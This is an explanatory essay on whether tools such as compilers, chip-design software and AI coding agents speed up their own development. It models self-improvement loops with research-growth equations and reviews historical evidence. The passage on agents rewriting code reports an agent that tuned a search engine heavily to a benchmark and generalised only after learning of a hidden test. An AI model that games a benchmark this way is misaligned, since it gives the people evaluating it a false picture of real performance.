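# Are computing tools already speeding up their own development? Evidence from compilers, chip design and AI coding

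## What a self-improvement loop is, and what its start would look like

In a self-improvement loop, a tool's output helps make the next version of that tool. Computing has had such loops for about seventy years. Chip design is a familiar example. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far more than any team could place by hand, so engineers rely on electronic design automation (EDA), the software that simulates, synthesises, lays out and checks chips. EDA programs run on existing processors. When a faster processor comes out, the same programs finish sooner on it, and engineers can use the time saved to try more designs for its successor.

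In a newer case, the AI company Anthropic uses its language model Claude to write code, including code used to build later versions of Claude. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

The feedback plainly exists in both cases. It is much harder to tell whether it has begun to make chips and AI systems improve faster, because both industries have also taken in much more money, staff and computing power over the years, which would have produced progress on their own.

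### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of self-improvement loops often conflate three claims. The weakest is that a loop exists, and showing that a tool's output went into its next version is enough to establish it.

A stronger claim is that the loop has sped up progress. The *onset* of a loop is the time from which it measurably raises the rate of improvement while other inputs stay fixed. Dating an onset requires comparing actual progress with the progress that would have happened without the tool, which nobody can observe.

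Stronger again is the claim of *self-sustaining acceleration*: progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as staff and computing power stop growing.

The existence of a loop is different from its start, though the two are easy to confuse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), a paper on catastrophic risks from AI, draws similar distinctions and adds that saving effort in one stage of research need not shorten the whole development cycle. If writing code takes up a quarter of the time between one model and the next, a tool that makes coding four times as fast shortens the cycle by about 19%. If the coding happens while everyone is waiting for a training run to finish, the cycle may not get shorter at all.

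A self-improvement loop can start before machines do all of the work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected that the argument in a risk report by Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before full automation.

### Good's argument and a disputed term

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

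Many have since questioned that certainty, as Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, remarked when he reprinted the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The doubtful step is the one from "better" to "explosion". Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. The improvements never stop, but the total gain never reaches 22%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the feedback runs into a bottleneck.

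Later writers called Good's process "recursive self-improvement", a term that now has several incompatible meanings. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reviewed more than two dozen publications since Good's and found that most of their terms appear only once. In a note for METR, two economists sort current users of "recursive self-improvement" by what they require. Some accept any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, while others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark use the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which they say does not exist yet. Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

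The technical literature has the same problem. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are applied to quite different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to one that conducts AI research. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The economics of research provides an exact form of that question.

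### The research equation

In 1995 Charles Jones, an economist now at Stanford University, proposed an equation for how research effort turns into better technology. With the exponents that Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses, it reads:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $dA/dt$ is the rate at which it improves, and $L$ is research effort. For chips, $A$ might be the number of transistors on a chip. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so $A$ triples when the same capability takes a third of the compute.

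The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If $\lambda = 1$, twice the effort yields twice the improvement; if $\lambda$ is below 1, some of the extra people duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) describes how much harder proportional improvements become as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the technology's growth rate, $L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$, so for a given $L$, a positive $\beta$ slows growth as $A$ rises. When $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries make it easier to add a fixed amount to $A$ but harder to increase it by another 1%.

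Hold research effort constant, and the sign of $\beta$ settles what happens:

- **Fading** ($\beta > 0$). The technology goes on improving at a falling rate. With $\beta = 1$, growth that starts at 10% a year is down to 5% after ten years.
- **Steady** ($\beta = 0$). Growth stays at 10% a year indefinitely. This is a knife-edge, since the slightest change in $\beta$ ends it.
- **Self-sustaining** ($\beta < 0$). Each advance makes the next proportional advance easier, and growth speeds up with no extra effort. With $\beta = -0.5$ and growth of 10% at the start, $A$ becomes infinite in year 20. No real technology could do that, so the equation must fail somewhere before then.

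Economists have found fading nearly everywhere they have looked. Jones reports estimates of $\beta$ from about 0.2 for the density of computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields, with a value near 3 for the American economy as a whole. A technology with a positive $\beta$ can still grow steadily for decades if research effort keeps growing. If effort grows at a rate $n$, the technology's growth rate settles at $\lambda n/\beta$. Smooth exponential growth can therefore come entirely from hiring ever more researchers, with no contribution from a self-improvement loop.

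### When the technology does some of the research

In Jones's equation the technology affects research only through the stock of past discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues add a further route. Better algorithms ($A$) make AI systems more capable ($C$), and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the others stay fixed. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

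$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\dot A$ is shorthand for $dA/dt$. The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which equals $1-\beta$ in Jones's equation. The second multiplies the two links of the loop: how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, and how much the pace of discovery rises with capability.

The threshold is one because the growth rate is $\dot A$ divided by $A$, which rises only if a 1% gain in $A$ brings more than a 1% gain in $\dot A$. For example, if the direct elasticity is 0.4, 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.2%, then the loop contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The sum is 0.8, and growth fades unless outside inputs keep rising. If 1% more capability instead raised the pace of discovery by 0.35%, the sum would be 1.1 and growth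 would speed up even without rising outside inputs. Capability has no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect the condition, because a change of scale that doubles one link halves the other and leaves their product the same. The same reasoning applies to chips, with the speed of EDA software replacing $C$. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate in their first rough calibration that the sum is below one but rising.

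A sum above one today may not stay above one next year, because elasticities change as the technology advances. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI tools are good at improving only one of them. Cutting that process's computing by 90% would reduce the total by 45%. Eliminating it would reduce the total by 50%, and any further gains would have to come from the other process. Gains are also limited when a process is already close to its maximum efficiency. Code that runs at half of a chip's maximum efficiency, for example, can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for such reasons, and they list several other inputs that could hold back the loop, including human judgement, data and computing power for experiments.

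They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Progress in the narrow abilities could speed up for some time without a matching speedup in the broad ones.

Revenue can also create a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to train still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as a real feedback loop and give a longer condition that includes it. The revenue loop does not count towards an onset as defined above, because the other inputs are growing. Excluding it is a choice of definition, but a useful one, because otherwise any profitable industry that reinvests its earnings would qualify.

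### A one-time gain that looks like an onset

A single good tool is the hardest thing to tell apart from the start of a self-improvement loop. Suppose $\lambda = \beta = 1$, so that $dA/dt = L$, and research effort $L$ grows by 10% a year. The level of technology $A$ then also grows by 10% a year and is always ten times the current effort. For example, when $L$ is 10 units a year, $A$ is 100.

Now a tool arrives that doubles every researcher's effective effort, once. Effort jumps from 10 to 20 units, and growth from 10% to 20%. But the technology is now growing by 20% a year while the effort behind it still grows by only 10%, so each year's additions become a smaller share of what is already there. After $t$ years the growth rate is

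$$10\% \times \frac{2e^{0.1t}}{2e^{0.1t}-1}$$

which comes to about 12% after ten years and goes on sinking towards 10%. In the end the technology is twice as advanced as it would have been, permanently, and grows no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect, by contrast, raises the growth rate lastingly.

A loop can produce a growth effect while still being far from self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that, instead of the one-time tool, tools improve along with the technology, so that each 1% gain in $A$ adds 0.5% to effective research effort. The direct elasticity is zero and the loop contributes 0.5, half of what the condition requires. Growth still climbs from 10% towards 20% and stays there as long as the number of researchers keeps rising by 10% a year. If hiring stopped at that point, growth would halve within ten years.

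| Years since the change | Growth after a one-time doubling of effort | Level of technology, relative to no tool | Growth with a loop of strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 18.3% | 1.10 | 10.5% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 1.26 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 1.39 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 12.3% | 1.63 | 14.6% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 1.86 | 17.6% |
| 30 | 10.3% | 1.95 | 19.1% |

For the first seven years, growth is faster with the one-time tool than with the real loop. An observer with three years of data would see growth averaging nearly 18% after the tool arrived and would be tempted to conclude that a loop had started. With the real loop, growth would have risen gradually by only 1.5 percentage points, which the observer might well dismiss as noise.

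How long the false signal lasts depends on $\beta$. Jones gives a formula for the time in which growth moves halfway back to its long-run rate:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{\beta g^*}\ln\!\left(\frac{g_0+g^*}{g_0}\right)$$

where $g_0$ is growth just after the change and $g^*$ the long-run rate. With $\beta = 1$, a jump from 10% to 20% is half undone in about four years. With $\beta = 3$ and the same two growth rates it takes sixteen months, and the lasting gain in level is only 26%. With $\beta = 0.2$, the estimate for chip density, it takes twenty years and the technology ends up 32 times as advanced. So in the very industry with the longest record of tools that help to make better tools, a one-time gain could pass for a permanent change in the growth rate for most of an engineer's career.

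Jones attributes about 80% of the growth in American income per person since 1950 to level effects, such as longer schooling and a larger share of the workforce in research. These effects cannot continue forever, but they lasted for more than half a century.

Self-sustaining acceleration can be just as hard to see at the start. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a threshold much like that of Cunningham and colleagues by a separate route, as a ratio:

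$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The numerator contains $a$, the gain in research productivity from a small step in AI capability, and $\chi$, the fraction of that gain which survives testing, review and deployment into the next system. The denominator $\sigma$ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. An extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above one, and shrinks if it is below one. Burtsev calls the crossing of this threshold "onset", a stricter event than the onset defined above. In the basic model, more staff or computing power speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Just above the threshold, an extra gain grows very slowly. With a ratio of 1.1, and with the pace of research, the difficulty and the half-year delay at the start of Burtsev's reference scenario, it takes close to ninety years to double. These settings are assumed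 rather than measured, but under other settings too, fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a loop sustains itself.

### Signs an observer could look for

The most direct sign is that people finish tasks faster, though they may be finishing less valuable tasks. In a METR (2026) survey of technical workers about AI tools, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while median estimates of the gain in the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold.

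More output is easier to count, but the count can rise faster than the amount of useful work. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality.

A bend in the progress curve is a measure of the technology itself instead of individual workers, but many things besides a loop can cause one. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested whether capabilities had accelerated, one possible explanation it considered was a separate trend line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique of that kind can raise or steepen the curve without a loop. So can a change in which companies make up the total. Todd, in *Are the last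 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

Progress that outpaces measured inputs comes closest to the definition of an onset, but this evidence is only as reliable as the measurement of those inputs. Jones suspects that statistics generally undercount research effort, and any effort they miss will look like a productivity gain. AI poses a further problem because researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that many algorithmic advances help mainly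 at large scale. Some of the improvement usually credited to better algorithms may therefore be due to the bigger computers that made those algorithms worth using.

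## Compilers since the 1950s

A compiler is a program that translates code written in a language such as C or FORTRAN into instructions that a processor executes. Most compilers also optimise, rearranging the instructions to make the program run faster. For instance, if a loop repeats a calculation whose result never changes, the compiler can move the calculation outside the loop.

A compiler is a program, so it can translate and optimise its own source code. This makes it the clearest early example of a self-improvement loop. A chip design program also helps to speed itself up, but only after someone has paid for, manufactured and installed a new chip. A compiler can speed itself up in minutes on the same machine, without extra money or staff that could also explain the improvement.

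### What FORTRAN cost and what it saved

IBM's FORTRAN compiler, released in 1957 for the 704 computer, was the first to show that automatically translated code could compete with good hand-written code. The motive was economic. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalled that a computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging thus made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of running a computer.

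Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) reported in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that the compiler took 18 man-years of work over two and a half years. They said coding in FORTRAN took between a quarter and a twentieth of the time it took in assembly language, a symbolic form of the machine's own instructions, though this ratio was hard to estimate accurately. In their one detailed example, a programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours, and the IBM 704 turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. He guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The compiler's developers chose the example themselves, and they warned that such a case seldom gives a good measure of a system.

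More useful figures come from a customer, General Motors Research Laboratories, where George Ryckman supervised computer operations when FORTRAN arrived. He reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding there by a factor of 5 to 10, but cut the total cost of a typical job, including computer time, only by a factor of 2½. The two figures are compatible if, for example, coding made up 70% of the cost of a job, since reducing that part by a factor of 5 to 10 would reduce the total by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. Ryckman added that the saving soon became impossible to track because people began to write larger and more complex programs.

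FORTRAN was still worth the effort of developing it. By late 1958 about 60 sites had a 704, so the development effort came to less than four man-months per site. But FORTRAN saved work for engineers and scientists, not for the team that built it. The team wrote the compiler by hand, and it contained about 25,000 machine instructions, according to Backus (1958) in *Automatic Programming*. Better compilers did not follow quickly either. In Backus's judgement, no other compiler matched FORTRAN's optimisation of loops until the middle and late 1960s, and the original FORTRAN IV compiler produced worse code than FORTRAN II.

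### How a compiler compiles itself

The loop closes when the developers write a compiler in the language it translates. Backus credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of such a compiler, in 1954. There is an obvious chicken-and-egg problem, since nothing can yet translate the new compiler's source code. An older compiler for the same language solves it. Call the older compiler $C_0$ and the new source code $S$. The developers then proceed as follows:

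1. They compile $S$ with $C_0$. The result, $C_1$, translates programs as $S$ prescribes, but its own instructions are the work of the old compiler and may be slow.
2. They compile $S$ again, this time with $C_1$. The result, $C_2$, has the benefit of the new optimisations in its own instructions.
3. They compile $S$ once more with $C_2$, which gives $C_3$.

$$C_1 = C_0(S), \qquad C_2 = C_1(S), \qquad C_3 = C_2(S) = C_2$$

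$C_3$ is identical to $C_2$, bit for bit, because $C_1$ and $C_2$ follow the same rules, those in $S$, and differ only in how fast they run. Given the same input, they must produce the same output. Mathematicians call such a result a fixed point. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, test for it because a difference between the second and third versions means something has gone wrong.

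The speed gain stops at the same point. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, used GCC as one of the test programs for a different compiler and found that GCC ran 2.8 times as fast with optimisation as without. Suppose that $C_0$ does not optimise at all, that $S$ gives a gain of this size, and that $C_1$ takes 28 minutes to compile $S$. $C_2$ and every later compiler in the series would then take 10 minutes to compile $S$.

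Yudkowsky has used the optimising compiler to show that a tool can improve itself without setting off an intelligence explosion. Running the compiler on itself makes it faster but no better at optimising, because somebody still has to think of each new optimisation and write it down. In the research equation, this is a pure level effect. The extra speed adds no new optimisations to $S$, so the second link of the loop has an elasticity of about zero.

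Speed could still help indirectly. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) explains that an optimising compiler faces search problems too hard to solve exactly and has very little time for them. A faster compiler could search through more options in the same time and so produce better code, including when it compiles itself. Historical evidence is needed to show whether this has happened.

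### Faster programs

In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed a deliberately deflating counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. Proebsting's Law holds that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 *years*. Scott explains the calculation. Optimised programs run about four times as fast as unoptimised ones, and compiler research had been going on for about 36 years, which gives two doublings, or one every 18 years. Proebsting chose both figures so that the result would echo Moore's law.

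Scott then ran the test Proebsting had suggested, compiling a set of standard programs with and without optimisation and comparing their speeds. On average, the optimised versions ran 3.3 times as fast for ordinary programs and 8.1 times as fast for scientific ones. Spread over the 45 years since 1955, these gains come to roughly 3% and 5% a year, compared with the 60% a year that Scott estimated for hardware at the time.

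The test is seriously flawed because, as Lopes and Regehr point out, "unoptimised" has no objective meaning, and Scott's own compiler still made some improvements with optimisation switched off. If the test worked, the ratio for ordinary programs should also have grown, from 3.3 in 2001 to more than 8 by 2025. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) measured 2.44 with a recent compiler on a later edition of the same benchmark. The programs and machines differ too much to conclude that optimisers have got worse, but the result makes it hard to treat the ratio as a record of progress. Averaging the ratio over 45 years also assumes that the gains arrived evenly, but the developers of the 1957 FORTRAN compiler already considered its output about as efficient as hand-written code.

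A better method is to compile the same program with an old and a new compiler and run both results on the same machine. Da Silva and colleagues did this with versions 5 and 14 of GCC, released nine years apart, but used only one artificial program. At the highest optimisation level they tested, the program compiled with the newer version took about 27% less time, close to the rate in Proebsting's Law. A 2022 blog post that shares Scott's title, *On Proebsting's Law*, compared versions of LLVM, GCC's main rival, from 2010 and 2020. Most of the code ran only 10–20% faster with the newer one. The post suggested changing the law's 18 years to 50, but stressed that this was an evening's experiment on one carefully hand-tuned graphics library.

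| Test | Comparison | Speed gain | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's own sum | optimised and unoptimised | 4× (assumed) | 36 years | 4% |
| Scott, ordinary programs | optimised and unoptimised | 3.3× | 45 years | about 3% |
| Scott, scientific programs | optimised and unoptimised | 8.1× | 45 years | about 5% |
| da Silva and colleagues, GCC | old and new compiler | 1.4× | 9 years | 3–4% |
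| Blog post of 2022, LLVM | old and new compiler | 1.1–1.2× | 10 years | 1–2% |

None of these estimates suggests that progress accelerated, though compilers have compiled themselves for decades, long enough for acceleration to appear. The estimates don't show how hard the gains were to find, because none of the tests includes the number of people who worked on compilers.

The comparisons of old and new versions also show that the compilers themselves became slower. GCC 14 took about 42% longer than GCC 5 to compile the same program, and LLVM 11 took about twice as long as LLVM 2.7 to produce optimised code. GCC's developers normally build it with itself, so the 42% already includes the speed-up from GCC's better optimisation of its own code. Developers did accept slower compilation in exchange for better code, as the indirect route requires, but this slowed the compilers far more than self-compilation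 sped them up.

### Faster programmers

Proebsting concluded that researchers might do better to work on programmers' productivity. The gains claimed there are much larger. *Yannis's Law*, a web page that disputes complaints about a lack of progress in software development, proposes by analogy with Moore's and Proebsting's laws that programmer productivity doubles every six years. The argument, reprinted in the blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* (2005), rests on a small indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas described in 1972. Writing the program took a week or two then, but by 2003 a good programmer needed only an hour or two, a 40-fold gain in 31 years. However, this figure comes from one short, famous exercise whose solution programmers already knew, and it is weak evidence about large projects, where people spend much of their time deciding what to build.

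Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made that distinction the basis of his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. He divided the difficulties of software into the essential and the accidental. Working out exactly what a program must do, and how its parts fit together, is essential. Expressing the design in a language that a machine can run is accidental, and this is the part that tools such as compilers remove. If accidental work takes up a share $a$ of all effort, a perfect tool raises productivity by a factor of

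$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

If $a$ is one half, the largest possible gain is a factor of two. A tenfold gain requires $a$ to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was still that high after high-level languages had reduced it. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

The formula describes a one-time gain with an upper limit, and the General Motors figures look much like that. Brooks's argument is weaker when applied to a tool that can also do design work, because machines are then no longer limited to the accidental part of programming. Brooks discussed the artificial intelligence of his day, chiefly expert systems built from hand-written rules, and expected it to be useful but not to produce a leap in productivity.

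Programmers write new compiler optimisations, so compilers can speed up their own development by making programmers more productive, rather than by making programs faster. High-level languages have spared compiler writers the kind of hand-coding that FORTRAN's developers did. Much of this gain seems to have gone into bigger compilers. A single component of LLVM, which replaces short sequences of instructions with more efficient ones, had 30,000 lines of C++ when Lopes and Regehr described it. The entire FORTRAN compiler had 25,000 machine instructions, and one line of C++ usually does the work of several machine instructions. The extra code handles more processors, more languages and many rarer cases, which helps to explain how programmers could become far more productive while compiled programs became only a few per cent faster each year.

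### Machine learning and AI agents

Compilers use rules of thumb to make many decisions, such as whether to copy a short function into the place that uses it instead of jumping to it. When Lopes and Regehr reviewed the field in 2018, most research on machine learning for compilers aimed to improve these rules, and little of it sought new optimisations. Google's MLGO project later replaced LLVM's rule for copying functions with a trained model, and made programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's own size-saving setting did. A compiler compiled with MLGO can be smaller too, but its smaller size does not help to produce a better rule, so, as in ordinary self-compilation, one improvement does not lead to the next.

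AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, went further by searching for new sequences of machine instructions. It found faster routines for sorting very short lists, which LLVM's developers added to their standard C++ library. DeepMind reported speed gains of up to 70% on short lists and about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. LLVM is itself written in C++, so these routines can speed up the compiler too, but sorting is a small part of its work. AlphaDev's own search got no comparable speedup, but its successor, AlphaEvolve, sped up code that Google uses to train the models AlphaEvolve runs on.

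By 2026 AI agents could write a whole compiler. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. Comparing this with FORTRAN's 18 man-years overstates the gain in productivity, because FORTRAN's team had to invent many of its methods. The agents had existing test suites and, when they got stuck on Linux, could use the established compiler GCC as a reference to find their mistakes. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment. Even with all its optimisations on, the new compiler produced slower code than GCC does with its optimisations off.

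The compiler also could not take part in the classic loop of compilers compiling themselves, because the agents had written it in Rust and it compiles C. Anthropic benefited less directly, by gaining experience in running teams of agents and a demanding test for successive versions of Claude. Carlini does not estimate how much that sped up later work.

Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, reviewed the code soon afterwards. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that AI coding automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. This is close to the distinction Brooks drew forty years earlier. Lattner was judging a model from February 2026, and stronger ones have followed.

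Agents can also speed up a program by rewriting its source code, which compilers do only within narrow limits. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, reports gains of 2 to 20 times from agents that repeatedly revised code and measured the result. At Proebsting's rate, compilers would take 18 years to achieve a twofold gain and 78 years to achieve a twentyfold gain. The comparison favors the agents, because a compiler must improve every program it receives, while an agent can concentrate on one program and one benchmark. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search engine and tuned it heavily to the benchmark. The agent made more general improvements only after learning that there would be a separate, hidden test.

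AI can speed up its own development most directly by improving kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's arithmetic on graphics chips. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a Compiler*, investigate whether language models can replace the optimising part of the compiler for Triton, a language for writing kernels. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, asks whether AI still needs such compilers. He quotes the developers of TVM, a machine-learning compiler, who say it does because agents would otherwise have to rebuild the same basic tools each time they worked on a kernel. Unlike self-compilation, faster kernels make computing cheaper for the models that write them, with or without a compiler, and developers can spend the savings on training a better optimiser.

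## Chip design software from the 1970s to the 2010s

The chip industry has records of how much human effort its progress took, which speed tests of compilers don't measure. From the 1990s, its trade bodies published estimates of how much one engineer could design in a year, and economists later measured the research effort behind Moore's law.

### From specification to layout

Engineers designing a digital chip start from a specification of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. They then describe its logic at the register-transfer level (RTL), in text that resembles a computer program. This text defines which numbers the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. The next step is to produce a netlist, which lists the logic gates (small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR) and the connections between them. *Improving Chip Design Enablement for Universities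 in Europe* (2025) calls everything up to a verified netlist the front end. In the back end, engineers give each gate a position, connect the gates with wires and produce a file of geometric shapes. A factory uses this file to make the masks that print the layers of the chip.

Engineers check the design at every stage, because a mistake that reaches manufacture can require new masks and another wait for the factory. Verification engineers, who do this checking, outnumbered designers two to one on microprocessor teams in 2001, according to *Design* (2001), a chapter of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint 15-year forecast of its technical needs.

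Chip layouts already contained an enormous amount of detail in the 1990s. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), the chip designer Charles Seitz shows a one-page plot of a square of chip layout a quarter of a millimetre on a side. Plotting the whole chip, which was two centimetres on a side, would have taken 6,400 such pages.

### What the tools took over

Engineers drew chip layouts by hand before the 1980s, according to *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025). Software first helped them check their designs. The University of California, Berkeley, released SPICE in the early 1970s, a program that let engineers test a circuit before building it. The engineer lists the components and their connections. SPICE turns the list into equations, using the rule that the current flowing into a junction must equal the current flowing out, and solves them in tiny time steps. Tools for analog circuits,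 which handle continuous signals such as sound or radio waves, advanced little beyond this for decades. Most analog designers still worked by hand in 2007, with a SPICE-like simulator and a layout editor, according to *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007). Analog circuits usually fill only a small part of a mixed chip, but they often delayed the whole design.

The Mead–Conway method, which Carver Mead and Lynn Conway taught in a 1980 textbook, was a set of conventions rather than a program. It replaced each factory's long list of minimum widths and spacings with simple multiples of one length, λ (lambda). For example, a wire might have to be at least 2λ wide. When a factory could print finer features, engineers could reduce λ and keep the same drawing, and halving λ cut the chip's area to a quarter. *Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities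 for 2025* (2020) credits these rules with letting people who were not transistor specialists lay out circuits effectively.

Placement and routing programs then took over much of the drawing. Placement is a search problem with far too many possible arrangements to try them all. Simulated annealing, a method from 1983, starts with a poor arrangement and swaps gates at random. It keeps every swap that shortens the wires, and it sometimes keeps one that lengthens them, with probability

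$$e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where $\Delta$ is the added length and $T$ is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. When $T$ equals $\Delta$, the program accepts 37% of such swaps. At a tenth of that temperature it accepts about one in 22,000. The early tolerance for bad swaps keeps the search from getting stuck in the first mediocre arrangement it finds.

Logic synthesis, which *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* dates to 1984, does for chips what a compiler does for programs. It translates the RTL text into gates and simplifies the result. This let engineers write that two numbers should be added without drawing an adder.

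In the 1990s companies also began to reuse blocks, such as a processor core or a memory controller, from earlier chips or from other companies. An executive quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* credits transistor-level design, design with ready-made cells and reuse with a productivity gain of roughly tenfold each. Multiplied together, the three would give a thousandfold gain, but these are an insider's round numbers, not measurements.

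### How one generation of chips designed the next

A faster chip can improve its successor through better placement. If a placement program runs overnight on a computer that is twice as fast, it tries twice as many swaps and will usually find an arrangement with shorter wires. Signals then have less distance to travel, so the new chip can run faster.

Seitz described the loop as technology "feeding on itself". He said designers always wished they could run their tools on the chip they were designing, but had to use computers built from the previous generation of chips. He also observed that the technology was improving exactly as fast as the demands on the tools were growing.

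His observation explains how the loop could run for decades without shortening design times. Suppose each generation of chips has twice as many gates and runs software twice as fast. If a program's work grows in proportion to the number of gates, the program takes as long as before. If the work grows with the square of that number, the running time doubles with each generation, and after five generations it is 32 times as long. ITRS reported that by 2001 the largest chip designs exceeded the size limits of the industry's EDA programs, and engineers had to split the designs into pieces.

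Seitz's favourite rule for designers was "Do not design what the simulator cannot simulate." Better simulators saved time, and under this rule they also widened the range of circuits a careful engineer would attempt.

### The design productivity gap

In the 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, warned that designers were falling behind. According to the best-known version of the warning, the number of transistors available on a chip grew by 58% a year, while the number one designer could handle grew by only 21%. In *Design Technology Productivity in the DSM Era* (2001), Kahng inferred that the cost of designing a transistor rises exponentially relative to the cost of making one.

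If both rates held and companies designed every new transistor from scratch, teams would have to grow by 31% a year (1.58/1.21 = 1.31). A team of 50 would reach about 720 people in ten years.

Sources differ on the first of the two rates. William Spencer, who represented SEMATECH in the chapter with Seitz, gave roughly 60% and 20%, and described the growing gap as the consensus of a group of experts. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, quotes SEMATECH's 1997 warning as 40% and 20%. Much of the difference comes from the version of Moore's law used, since doubling every 18 months means growth of 58% a year and doubling every two years means about 40%. Over a decade, the team of 50 grows to about 230 with Foster's figures and to nearly 900 with Spencer's.

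Foster writes that "the industry never felt the effects". Besides using better tools, companies could avoid them by hiring more designers, reusing old blocks, or filling the chip with memory, which repeats one small cell millions of times. Kahng cites a Japanese analysis which found that memory would cover 94% of a chip by 2014 if productivity grew as expected and companies did not increase their design effort. Kahng objected that chips full of memory and reused logic are less valuable. That loss of value does not show up in a simple count of transistors.

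The gap between chip complexity and design productivity has outlasted the forecasts. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* still gives growth rates of roughly 50% a year for complexity and 20% for productivity, and says verification now takes up to 70% of the effort on some projects.

### What a chip would have cost with the tools of 1990

The 2001 ITRS chapter estimated that a chip for a handheld organiser, with three million logic gates, cost about $15.1 million to design and would have cost $342.4 million without the advances in design technology since 1993.

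The calculation starts from an estimate by the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest that a designer completed 4,000 gates a year in 1990. The analysts then multiplied this figure by an assumed gain for each later advance:

| Year | Advance | Gain | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
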